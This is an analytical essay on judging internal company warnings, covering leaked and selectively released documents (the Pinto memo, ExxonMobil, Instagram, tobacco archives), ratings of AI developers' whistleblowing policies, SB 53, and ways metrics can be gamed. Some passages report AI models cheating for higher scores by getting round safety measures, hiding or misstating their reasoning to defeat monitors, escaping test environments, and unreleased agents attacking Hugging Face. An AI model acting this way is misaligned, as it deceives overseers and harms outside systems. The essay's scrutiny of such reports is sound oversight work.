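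His interview did not clearly predict the events of 2026, because his complaint was about research papers. He said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what researchers could publish. Two years later, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs alleged that public relations staff had overruled the safety team on a different matter, police referrals. OpenAI denies the allegation. Anyone who counts his remark as a prediction of the second dispute should also count his other remarks, including those that events have not yet confirmed.

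The 2026 resignations are no easier to score. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), published on 12 February, reported that one researcher had left Anthropic and another had left OpenAI citing ethical concerns, while a third person, still at OpenAI, wrote that he finally felt "the existential threat that AI is posing". The shooting in Tumbler Ridge had happened two days earlier, but none of the concerns Axios summarised was about violent users, the danger some OpenAI staff had pointed out eight months before. Axios also noted that most people at these companies remained optimistic, which news coverage of departures can obscure.

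*Gambling with our lives* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reported that another researcher quit Anthropic in September 2026 and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". A senior colleague publicly agreed. The predicted outcome is clear, but if it happened nobody would be left to record it, and because the warning has no date, each year without a catastrophe is compatible with it. Such a warning can be tested only through smaller events that should come first if it is correct, such as models escaping their test environments more often as they become more capable.

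The most detailed of the general warnings came on 24 November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, some of them outside the companies. According to her sources, models that learn by trial and error become better at cheating for a higher score, including by getting round safety measures, and the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write out a misleading version of it, which undermines the monitors that read it. Some of the sources thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

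Two dozen people are a small part of two large workforces, and a journalist looking for worried employees will find some. An anonymous survey of all staff would show how common the fear is. The companies' replies neither confirmed nor denied the fear. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even at a cost, and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

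Researchers could check parts of the report fairly soon by measuring how often a model's written reasoning differs from what it did, and whether that rate rises with each generation. Checking the sources' fear that executives will choose profit over safety would require a record of who objected to each release and what the executives decided. The claim that release would be dangerous is the hardest to check, because the companies may respond by not releasing the models. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and unreleased models had already taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the next failure happens inside a company, the employees' warning will have been partly right, but the public will find out only if the company discloses the failure, a victim notices or somebody leaks it.

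## What leaked and selectively released documents can show

Most of what outsiders know about warnings inside companies comes from documents that somebody chose to publish or describe. Selective release means publishing only some of a set of documents, chosen by someone with a stake in which ones appear. Both companies and their critics do this. A memo that looks damning in a newspaper may have received a prompt and sensible reply, or it may have been one of a hundred that managers ignored.

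### Five routes to the public

| Route | Who chooses | What tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|
| A leaker | An employee, from the files she can open | Replies in other people's inboxes, later drafts, ordinary documents |
| A newspaper | Reporters and editors, from what their sources provide | Whatever does not bear on the story, and often the full text |
| A lawsuit | The other side's lawyers, within limits set by a judge | Confidential legal advice, and files on subjects outside the dispute |
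| A legislature | Members and staff preparing a hearing | Documents on subjects the hearing does not cover |
| The company | Managers and their lawyers | Candid remarks, early drafts and anything hard to defend |

An early draft of a memo may be more alarming than the version its author sent. She may have corrected her figures, or a manager may have told her to tone it down. Someone who has only one leaked version cannot tell which happened.

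Lawsuits usually produce the fullest record, since lawyers can demand the reply as well as the memo. But people sue after something has gone wrong, so the companies with the best-documented warnings are again selected on the outcome. Hardly any release by the other four routes includes the number of documents the published ones were chosen from.

### Ten memos from each of two firms

Suppose two firms, Alder and Birch, each hold 1,000 memos about a product. A worried employee at each firm leaks ten alarming memos to a newspaper.

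| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Memos in the files | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Alarming memos | 20 | 100 |
| Alarming memos that leak | 10 | 10 |
| Alarming memos expected in a random 50 | 1 | 5 |

Birch has five times as many alarming memos as the other firm, but readers see ten from each and may well conclude that the two are equally troubled. The leaked memos prove that the warnings existed, and their wording may show that somebody named the failure before it happened. Readers can't tell from them how often staff at either firm wrote such memos.

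Fifty memos drawn at random would be more useful for telling the two firms apart. The chance that none of the 50 was alarming would be more than one in three for Alder and about one in 200 for Birch. A reader who found four or five alarming memos in such a sample could be fairly confident that it came from a firm like Birch.

As with Firms A and B, even the true totals would not show which firm was more dangerous. Judging that would also require the managers' replies, which a leaker often does not have.

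### The Pinto memo

The Ford Pinto's fuel tank could rupture when another vehicle hit the car from behind. Mother Jones (1977) printed a table from an internal Ford memorandum that compared the cost of preventing fuel leaks with the value of the lives and vehicles saved.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
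| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The table became famous as proof that Ford had decided to let Pinto drivers burn because repairs would cost more. In a reference entry on the litigation, Leigey and Stelzmiller (2022) still say that Ford found it cheaper to pay for lawsuits than to correct the design.

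Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, challenged this reading in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991). According to Overlawyered, a legal commentary site that recommends his article, Schwartz found that the memo concerned American cars in general, and fires after rollovers, not the rear-end collisions for which the Pinto became notorious. He also found that it did not consider what lawsuits would cost Ford, and that it was written for federal regulators, who themselves put a money value on lives saved when they assessed new rules.

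A draft Wikipedia article gives a similar account. Ford's safety engineering staff prepared the analysis in 1973 for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, to support the company's objection to a proposed fuel system standard. They based the values for deaths and serious burns on figures the agency had calculated the year before.

A careful reader in 1977 could have worked out from the printed table that the calculation was not about the Pinto. The table's heading refers to a rollover test, and it covers 11 million cars and 1.5 million light trucks, far more than Ford could have sold of any one model. Most readers presumably remembered the dollar value placed on a life rather than these details.

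The memo is not a warning under the definition used here, because Ford wrote it for an outside body to argue against a safety rule. That argument is open to criticism too. If the agency had valued a life at about $690,000 instead of $200,000, the modification's benefits would have covered its cost. Schwartz's correction also does not clear Ford of blame for the Pinto. A California appeal court held the company responsible in 1981, in a case that did not depend on this table.

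The popular version of the Pinto story still influences how people read other companies' documents. Marcus, for example, compared the OpenAI emails with the Pinto scandal.

### ExxonMobil's files and its advertisements

In 2015, InsideClimate News and the Los Angeles Times published articles based on internal documents about climate change from the oil company Exxon, which merged with Mobil in 1999. ExxonMobil replied that the allegations rested on "deliberately cherry-picked statements". It posted some of the documents on its website and challenged people to read them all.

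Either side could find a quotation to support its case in one of the documents, an Exxon briefing from 1982. It stated that there was "currently no unambiguous scientific evidence that the earth is warming", but it also estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would raise the average temperature by about 1.3 to 3.1°C. The two statements are compatible because the company's scientists expected warming but thought nobody was likely to detect it before 1995, so a reader who saw only one of them would misunderstand what Exxon believed.

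Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, collected 187 documents. These included 22 internal documents that ExxonMobil had offered in its defence, and 36 advertisements, written in the style of editorials, that Mobil and later ExxonMobil had placed on the opinion page of The New York Times. Supran and Oreskes recorded whether each document accepted that global warming is real and caused by people, cast doubt on this, did both or took no position.

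| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Accepted that warming is real and human-caused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 39 (83%) |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 23 (66%) |
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| Newspaper advertisements | 36 | 26 | 3 (12%) |

Of the 26 advertisements that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. After counting all the documents, Supran and Oreskes concluded that ExxonMobil had misled the public. They did not accuse it of suppressing research, because its scientists had published a good deal, and they agreed with the company that its internal documents had broadly followed the science of the time.

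The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on how Supran and Oreskes treated early doubt. They excused doubt that warming was real in documents from 1990 or earlier, and doubt that people were causing it in documents from 1995 or earlier. Those were the years in which the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, first reached each conclusion. Without this allowance, only 3 of 18 internal documents accepted human-caused warming without qualification, 11 expressed both acceptance and doubt, and 4 expressed only doubt. The allowance is reasonable, because blaming a scientist for being unsure in 1982 of something settled later would be hindsight bias, but anyone who quotes the 80% should mention it.

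The internal documents are also hard to compare with the advertisements because they are mostly older. Nearly all of them date from before 1990, whereas the advertisements ran from 1989 to 2004, and the company's view may have changed. The peer-reviewed papers are a better comparison because many appeared in the same years as the advertisements that contradicted them. However, the 72 papers are not independent opinions, since one Exxon scientist, Haroon Kheshgi, co-authored 52 of them.

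ExxonMobil vice president Swarup (2020) gave the company's formal response in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. He objected that the study covered "less than 3%" of the available advertisements and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies before they merged. Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that at most 4% of the advertisements took any position on climate change, so most of the missing ones were irrelevant. They also pointed out that they had attributed each advertisement to the company that placed it.

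Both sides had a point about which advertisements to count. A researcher studying what the company told newspaper readers about climate change can reasonably ignore advertisements on other subjects, but one measuring how much of its advertising cast doubt on climate science needs to count them all. ExxonMobil and its predecessor ran one every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, about 1,500 in total.

The company was right that the first study had missed some advertisements. In an addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched a newspaper archive again and examined 1,448 in all.

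| Advertisements | Took a position | Expressed only doubt | Accepted human-caused warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 1989–2004 | 26 | 21 (81%) | 3 (12%) |
| Expanded search, 1989–2004 | 39 | 28 (72%) | 8 (21%) |
| Expanded search, 1972–2009 | 61 | 31 (51%) | 23 (38%) |

The original conclusion still held, since advertisements expressed doubt far more often than the company's scientific papers did, but the gap was smaller. The result for all years is the weakest, partly because more of the later advertisements accepted warming. Most of these only implied it, for example by discussing how to reduce emissions.

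Each side also accused the other of having an interest in the outcome. ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) objects that funds linked to the Rockefeller family paid for some of the journalism, and that Oreskes had declared the company guilty on Twitter two years before the study came out. The study acknowledges funding from the Rockefeller Family Fund and Harvard. Supran and Oreskes replied that Swarup's comment cited a critical review by an academic ExxonMobil had hired, and did not disclose the payment. ExxonMobil had accused them of cherry-picking, and in their Los Angeles Times op-ed, *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (2017), they made the same charge against the company, which had responded to a study of 187 documents by quoting a few sentences from two advertisements.

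These interests are good reasons to check the work, and critics can do so because the researchers published their coding rules and supporting quotations. One of the two researchers coded all the documents, and both independently coded a random 36 of them, agreeing on the overall position in 89% of cases. Two people who share a view of the company could still make the same mistakes, so a coder chosen by somebody neutral would have been more convincing.

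A later study led by Supran concluded that ExxonMobil's scientists had known as much about global warming as academic and government scientists did. The study is stronger evidence that the company had identified the risk than any single memo could be, because it compares the company's forecasts with those of other scientists.

### Instagram's slides

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported on Facebook's (now Meta's) internal research into teenagers and Instagram. Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken the research documents and also disclosed them to Congress. The Shorenstein Center's teaching case *Youth Online Harms and Project Daisy* (2023) uses her disclosure to raise the question of how much of a company's internal research should be public.

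The newspaper's most quoted line, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," came from a 2019 slide. Raychoudhury (2021), Facebook's head of research, replied for the company in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*, pointing out that the figure applied only to girls who had said they were struggling with body image. The newspaper had mentioned that the slide summarised research on girls with these problems, but a reader could easily miss this, and the slide's own headline left it out.

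Facebook asked girls who reported a problem whether Instagram made it better, made it worse or had no effect. The table gives some of the answers. Raychoudhury did not state the shares who answered "worse" for the last two problems, so those figures were calculated by subtracting the other answers from the total.

| Problem | Better | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
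| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | 38% | 49% | 13% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | 32.5% |

Body image was the only one of 12 problems for which more girls answered "worse" than "better". The newspaper's account was accurate about that result but did not represent the others well. Facebook also chose its words carefully. Raychoudhury wrote that most girls with body image issues said Instagram had improved those issues or had no effect, which is true (67.5%). If the "no effect" answers are grouped with "worse" instead, the figure is 78%.

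The Journal and Facebook also used different denominators for suicidal thoughts. The Journal reported that, among teenagers with such thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that this was about 1% of everybody surveyed, or roughly 26 of 2,605 teenagers. Both can be right. The Journal's figures are more relevant to a doctor treating suicidal teenagers, and Facebook's to somebody estimating how many users are affected.

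Facebook released two sets of slides with its own notes. In *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*, it points out that fewer than 150 girls across six countries had answered the questions about body image, and that the research involved no clinical assessment. If the one-in-three figure came from those answers, sampling error alone could put the true share between about 25% and 40%. Raychoudhury added that another quoted finding, that teenagers blamed Instagram for anxiety and depression, came from focus groups of 40 people who already had such difficulties.

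Facebook's choice of documents weakened its objection that the samples were small. According to *This is Facebook's internal research on the mental health effects of Instagram*, a reporter on the story said that Facebook had published its two sets of slides minutes after the Journal gave it an hour's notice of publication. The Journal then released six documents, including ones that Facebook had left out, according to Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* (2021). *Research on Instagram and Teens*, a summary of the leaked research by the campaign group Fairplay, describes a survey of 50,590 people in ten countries about comparing one's appearance with others'. The objection was sound for the slides Facebook annotated, but not for that survey.

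Neither Facebook nor its critics could show what Instagram caused, because the research relied on teenagers' own impressions. According to *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?* in Science News Explores, Facebook's head of safety, Antigone Davis, told senators that the work was "not causal research". The same caution should apply to Facebook's claim that Instagram helps many struggling teenagers. Researchers interviewed by Michigan Public thought people should stop dwelling on small, inconclusive results, and wanted companies to design and test ways of helping.

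Raychoudhury also said that Facebook's slides highlight the worst possible results because the research is meant to find things to improve. If so, nearly every study would produce an alarming slide, and one such slide would be weak evidence of unusual danger. The slides still count as warnings. Science News Explores reports that the company wrote, in its own notes on a summary of the research, that the disturbing findings "should not be ignored". The slides do not record what managers decided next, so they cannot show whether managers ignored the findings.

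### What the tobacco archives allow

The largest collections of company documents come from lawsuits against cigarette manufacturers. In a 1998 settlement with American states, the main companies agreed to publish documents they had handed over in litigation. The University of California, San Francisco, keeps millions of them in a searchable online archive.

A historian with a collection of this size can do research that would be impossible with ten leaked memos. She can follow a memo to its recipient, look for the reply and see whether the company changed anything. She can also draw a random sample of research memos from one year and count how many were alarming, as in the example of Alder and Birch. If she finds a shocking sentence, she can check whether colleagues repeated it, disputed it or ignored it.

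The archive is still incomplete. It lacks documents that companies withheld because they claimed they were confidential legal advice, and any they had already thrown away. Searching also brings back some of the selection that the archive was meant to remove, because a search for "cancer" finds memos about cancer but not the ordinary ones around them. Most industries that avoided such lawsuits have no comparable archive, so researchers cannot easily check whether those industries' files are any less alarming.

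Supran and Oreskes's expanded study of ExxonMobil's advertisements is a useful model for studying warnings in a company's files. They listed their 13 main search terms, and eight assistants sorted 1,412 search results into relevant and irrelevant, keeping anything doubtful. To check consistency, all eight sorted the same random 100 documents, and they agreed in 92% of cases. The researchers then added documents from other searches, read the resulting set of 267, and reported how many took no position. A study of warnings should also record how many received a reply.

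### A checklist

The three disputes suggest seven things to check before drawing conclusions from an internal document.

| Check | Question | Case where it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Who wrote it, and for what purpose? | Ford wrote the Pinto memo to oppose a rule |
| Completeness | Is this the whole document? | Exxon's 1982 briefing supports opposite quotations |
| Date | What did people know at the time? | Doubt about warming was reasonable in 1982 |
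| Recipient | Who read it, and could they act? | Facebook's slides were for colleagues who knew their limits |
| Reply | What happened next? | Boisjoly's O-ring memo led Thiokol to form a team |
| Comparison set | What do similar documents contain? | Girls gave better answers on 11 other problems |
| Releaser's interest | Who gains from this selection? | Facebook published two sets of slides, and the Journal six |

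A document that fails several of these checks can still be genuine and important, but readers can infer less from it. If the recipient is unknown, for example, the document may prove that somebody saw a danger but not that managers ignored it.

### The checklist applied to OpenAI

The OpenAI material consists of employees' emails, which The New York Times saw and described, and the company's technical report on the Hugging Face breach.

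| Check | Employees' emails | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two unnamed employees raising a concern | The company, explaining a failure |
| Completeness | The newspaper described them without printing them | OpenAI published it but chose which records to use |
| Date | "Months before" the breach | Written about six weeks after it, with dated events |
| Recipient | Unnamed top executives | The public and, probably, investigators |
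| Reply | Executives reportedly gave priority to the schedule | Staff let the test continue, for reasons not given |
| Comparison set | No count of other concerns | No count of other alerts |
| Releaser's interest | The newspaper is suing OpenAI | OpenAI has a reputation to protect |

The executives' reply is the most serious part of the story about the emails, but its source is less clear than the complaint's. In DT Next's reprint, the reporters attribute the employees' worries to messages they viewed, but do not say whether they also saw the reply or heard about it from the employees. OpenAI did not dispute the exchange in the article, which makes it more credible without confirming the wording.

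The Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The lawsuit is a reason to ask what the reporters left out, but it gives little reason to suspect that they invented emails, since OpenAI has the originals and could expose a forgery. The employees may have had their own motives for choosing these messages over others.

OpenAI's report gives dates for the early signals, and other accounts agree with some of them. But a month after the report was published, the Times described the email exchanges as previously unreported, so the report evidently did not disclose them. OpenAI may have considered emails about monitoring to be outside the scope of a technical investigation. Someone who read only the report would have learned that an internal team saw early signs of trouble and that a monitoring tool raised an alert a month later, but not that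 executives had received a complaint.

The same article describes a dispute in which more of OpenAI's reply is public. In July, researchers at Hacktron, a security company, told OpenAI they had found a way into its systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. A leak of only his first message would have made OpenAI look worse than it deserved, and OpenAI could have made itself look better by announcing only the payment.

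Another group, the Objective-See Foundation, reported a flaw that exposed users' private chats. Patrick Wardle, one of its analysts, says the report went unaddressed until he contacted Stuckey and friends at OpenAI, which then fixed the flaw. OpenAI says it acted immediately on flaws reported by independent researchers. These two cases are easier to check than the emails because the people who complained gave their names. But they concern outsiders' reports about software, so they are only indirect evidence of how executives treat their own staff.

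More of the record may come out through the courts. Axios reported in August that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena about the breach, and that other state attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents. Investigators could ask for the full email exchange, with its dates and recipients, which would show what the employees predicted and how the executives answered. They could also ask for every other safety concern that reached the same executives in the first half of 2026, including those the executives acted on, which they would need to find out whether that answer was typical.

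## Measuring how AI developers handle warnings

No major AI company publishes figures on how well its system for handling staff concerns works, according to *AI Companies*, a campaign by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the industry. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reply OpenAI's executives reportedly gave the two employees was typical. Researchers have instead rated the companies' promises, some of which California has made compulsory.

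### Two ratings of the same promises

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. One of the 65 criteria was "speak-up culture", which covers channels for reporting problems and protection for those who use them. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, and OpenAI scored 25%. OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblower policy but does not commit the company to non-retaliation.

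The speak-up culture item probably has little effect on the overall score. Risk governance counts for a quarter of the total and contains 20 criteria, so the item would count for 1.25% if those criteria had equal weight. The researchers set the actual weights by judging how important each criterion was. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped G42 write the framework that received 90%.

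OpenAI's 25% is a poor guide even to what the company has promised, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks, and OpenAI forbids retaliation in a separate policy on raising concerns. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) took that policy into account and gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for its rules against retaliation. The index is less favourable to xAI than Stelling and colleagues are. They credited xAI's promise to protect staff who report imminent threats to government agencies, whereas the index quotes the same promise but gives the company's whistleblowing arrangements 1.0 out of 10 overall.

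The index scores nine companies on 29 whistleblowing items, taken mostly from international standards, and averages them in five groups.

| Group of items | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels for reporting | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Protection for people who report | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Investigation of reports | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Checks on the system itself | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
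| Protection specific to AI safety | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 |

The other five companies scored 1.0 or less. Even the top-scoring companies did much better at inviting concerns than at explaining what happens to them afterwards, which is what matters for the claim about handling. All nine scored 0 for measuring outcomes, such as how long investigations take and whether people who report concerns suffer for it. The institute gives a 0 wherever it finds no information, so a company that scored 0 may still measure outcomes.

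Scores for AI developers' whistleblowing policies have risen quickly. *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (Future of Life Institute, July 2025) gave Anthropic 2.4 and OpenAI 3.6, compared with 8.35 for the international standard it used as a benchmark. By the winter, the institute gave them 4.7 and 4.8. However, Google's average rose from 4.9 to 5.6 between the winter and the following summer, although Google told the institute that its policy had not changed since the previous year. Anthropic's latest rise of 1.0 and OpenAI's of 0.6 are therefore weak evidence of improvement.

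### Ratings of conduct

Both ratings mainly grade what companies have written. The exception is the index's "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record" indicator, for which the Future of Life Institute collects evidence of dismissals, gagging clauses, leaks and departures. The indicator's notes on best practice include an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, and no credible case of retaliation in the past 24 months. The indicator has no published score. Reviewers give each company one grade for governance as a whole, weighting each part of the evidence as they see fit.

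Meta's case shows why a company's conduct should be assessed separately from its policy. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir about it, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach.

Conduct is also harder to score fairly. The index records no whistleblower incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, but a company whose staff are too frightened to talk would have the same record. Counting allegations can make a company look worse than it is. For example, a count would include a Google sales employee in London's claims that the company retaliated against her for reporting a manager, even though a judge dismissed them.

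The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The four companies with the best policy scores have since disclosed that their models attacked outside systems, and they are the only companies to have done so if DT Next's list is complete. Factors other than policy could explain this overlap, because these companies build some of the most capable models, run many hacking tests and have searched their records for incidents. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to use the policy score to forecast safety.

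### What the law requires

California's *SB 53* requires large AI developers to let certain employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act.

According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, the company must send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, covering the investigation and any action taken. It must also give its officers and directors, except any implicated in the alleged wrongdoing, quarterly summaries of the reports and its responses, and notify staff of their rights in writing each year. The Future of Life Institute reports that Illinois has a similar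 rule on anonymous reports and monthly updates.

SB 53 requires companies to create much of the record a researcher would want, including the date of each report and a monthly account of the response. But companies owe these duties to the employee and the directors, so the public may never see the record. A company could also truthfully report no progress every month for a year.

California's general whistleblower law already protected employees who reported suspected violations of the law to the authorities, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. SB 53 also protects employees who report some dangers that are legal. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that developers may not stop covered employees from reporting these dangers inside or outside the company. However, an email about poor monitoring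 during tests might not qualify for protection unless the sender linked the problem to a catastrophe or a breach of SB 53.

Legislators also weakened the bill before passing it. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. AI companies use outside firms to test their models, so some of the people best placed to notice a fault may have no protection under the act.

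Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Measure 8.3 of the code concerns risk culture, and the index quotes two of its examples of a healthy one: telling workers about the whistleblower protection policy each year and making that policy easy to find, for instance on a website. Both are worth doing, but a company could do them for years without receiving any reports.

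### What the companies promise

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it acknowledges a report within 7 days and provides updates within 30. It did not choose the survey option that also included a final outcome within 90 days. It said its policy protects people who go to any agency that enforces laws or regulations.

According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's framework lets staff report breaches anonymously to the executive responsible for the framework, and provides a route to the board if the report concerns that executive. Anthropic also promised not to use non-disparagement terms that could discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. It scored 0 for deadlines because the institute found no commitment to acknowledge a report within a week or give feedback within three months.

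Google has a public code of conduct with reporting channels and a ban on retaliation, but no separate public policy. Meta makes its full policy available only to the people it covers. It is also developing a process that would send all reports of AI risks to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. That seems a poor arrangement for an employee concerned about a decision by one of those two executives.

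Promises may have little effect if staff don't know about them or don't believe them. In AIWI's interviews, a large share of current and former AI company insiders did not know about or understand their company's system. One of its survey respondents expected reporting to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone had taken whistleblowing training. AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed, and it is campaigning for companies to publish more. It also supported the institute's research on policies, so the two are not independent critics.

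### Six measures and how to game them

Some companies in other industries already publish whistleblowing statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so. AIWI suggests that AI developers report measures such as the number of concerns they receive and resolve, the share that are anonymous, and survey results on trust in the reporting system. The table gives formulas for six such measures. Each covers one year, and the company should calculate them only after the reply period has ended for every concern.

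| Measure | Formula | What a rise may mean | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerns per 100 staff | 100 × concerns received ÷ number of staff | More hazards, or more willingness to report | Have each team file something, or relabel concerns as questions |
| Share answered in time | Concerns with a full reply within 30 days ÷ concerns received | Better handling | Send quick replies that settle nothing |
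| Share leading to a change | Concerns that led to a change ÷ concerns closed | Better handling, or staff who report only when they are certain | Count trivial edits as changes |
| Share raised again | Closed concerns that somebody raises again ÷ concerns closed | Poor handling, or staff who feel free to persist | Log repeats as new concerns |
| Share anonymous | Anonymous concerns ÷ concerns received | More fear, or more trust in the anonymous channel | Make the anonymous form hard to find |
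| Fear of retaliation | Staff who expect to suffer for reporting ÷ staff who answered | More fear, or franker answers | Hold the survey after critics have left |

No measure would be safe to use alone. The next table shows invented results for a company with 2,000 staff that has just opened a better reporting channel.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns received | 60 (3 per 100 staff) | 120 (6 per 100 staff) |
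| Answered within 30 days | 30 (50%) | 96 (80%) |
| Led to a change | 15 (25%) | 24 (20%) |
| Raised again | 12 (20%) | 12 (10%) |
| Anonymous | 12 (20%) | 36 (30%) |
| Staff who fear retaliation | 25% | 18% |

The company made 24 changes, up from 15, and the number of people willing to sign their concerns rose from 48 to 84. A critic could still see bad signs in the doubling of concerns, the smaller share that led to a change, and the larger number of people withholding their names. Fear would have been a better explanation if signed concerns had fallen to 20 while anonymous ones rose to 36. As at Firm B, the doubling could still reflect more hazards.

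The share of warnings answered in time is the easiest measure to manipulate, and it can mislead even when nobody manipulates it. The emails about monitoring at OpenAI would probably count as a success on this measure, because executives reportedly replied, but as a failure on the share of warnings that led to a change. A company should not aim for 100% on the second measure, because some concerns are mistaken. Someone outside the team concerned could grade a sample of closed cases for severity, which would show whether managers are fixing the serious problems or only those that are easy to fix.

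A survey on fear needs to be published with its response rate. If 60% of staff reply and 20% of those say they are afraid, 12% of all staff have admitted to fear, but the true figure could be as high as 52% if everyone who didn't reply was also afraid. Staff turnover can also make the result look better, since frightened people may leave before the next survey. AIWI suggests recording how many people leave after making a report, which would help provided the company compares them with colleagues in similar jobs.

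People are more likely to game a figure once it affects somebody's bonus or a regulator's decision. If a regulator treated a high count of warnings as a bad sign, managers would discourage reports, and if it treated a high count as a good sign, they would ask for more. An auditor could partly guard against this by submitting realistic test concerns without telling managers which ones they are. Every company would face the same test concerns, so differences in their responses could not come from what their staff chose to report.

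### Nine companies are too few

Suppose that developers which handle warnings well have a serious failure in 5% of years, and those which handle them badly have one in 10%. A regulator would certainly want to know about a doubling of the risk. The number of organisation-years needed in each group to detect it is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two yearly failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). With rates of 5% and 10%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 company-years in each group. The nine companies in the index would take nearly a century to provide enough data for both groups.

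| Yearly failure rate with bad handling (5% with good) | Organisation-years in each group | Time for nine companies to provide them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 430 | 96 years |
| 20% | 73 | 16 years |
| 30% | 33 | 7 years |
| 50% | 12 | Under 3 years |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the companies divide evenly between the two groups and that each year is independent of the last, whereas a company that handles warnings badly this year will probably do so next year. The formula is also only approximate for the smallest groups. Only an enormous difference between the groups could show up within a few years, so a study of AI developers that found no link between handling and failures would offer almost no reassurance.

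### More events and smaller units

Near misses offer more data because they are more frequent. An AI agent that tries and fails to leave its test environment, for example, has caused a near miss. Suppose that well-run developers average four near misses a year and badly run ones eight. For counts of this kind, the calculation is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (λ₁ + λ₂) ÷ (λ₁ − λ₂)²

Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the two averages, and the formula gives a required sample of about six organisation-years in each group. Nine companies would supply that much data in less than a year and a half. The formula assumes that near misses are independent, but a single badly configured test can produce hundreds of blocked attempts in one night. Researchers should therefore count separate causes instead of alerts. They should also compare companies that monitor their tests equally closely, or the most careful one will appear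 to have the most near misses.

Existing proposals for incident reporting would not necessarily collect these events. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting adverse events, but describes it as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, whereas the Hugging Face breach began in tests. According to the California State Assembly analysis, legislators also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident in SB 53 to those that actually result in harm, so those categories leave out near misses.

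Counting near misses has the same limitation as counting leaks, because somebody would still have to show that they lead to disasters.

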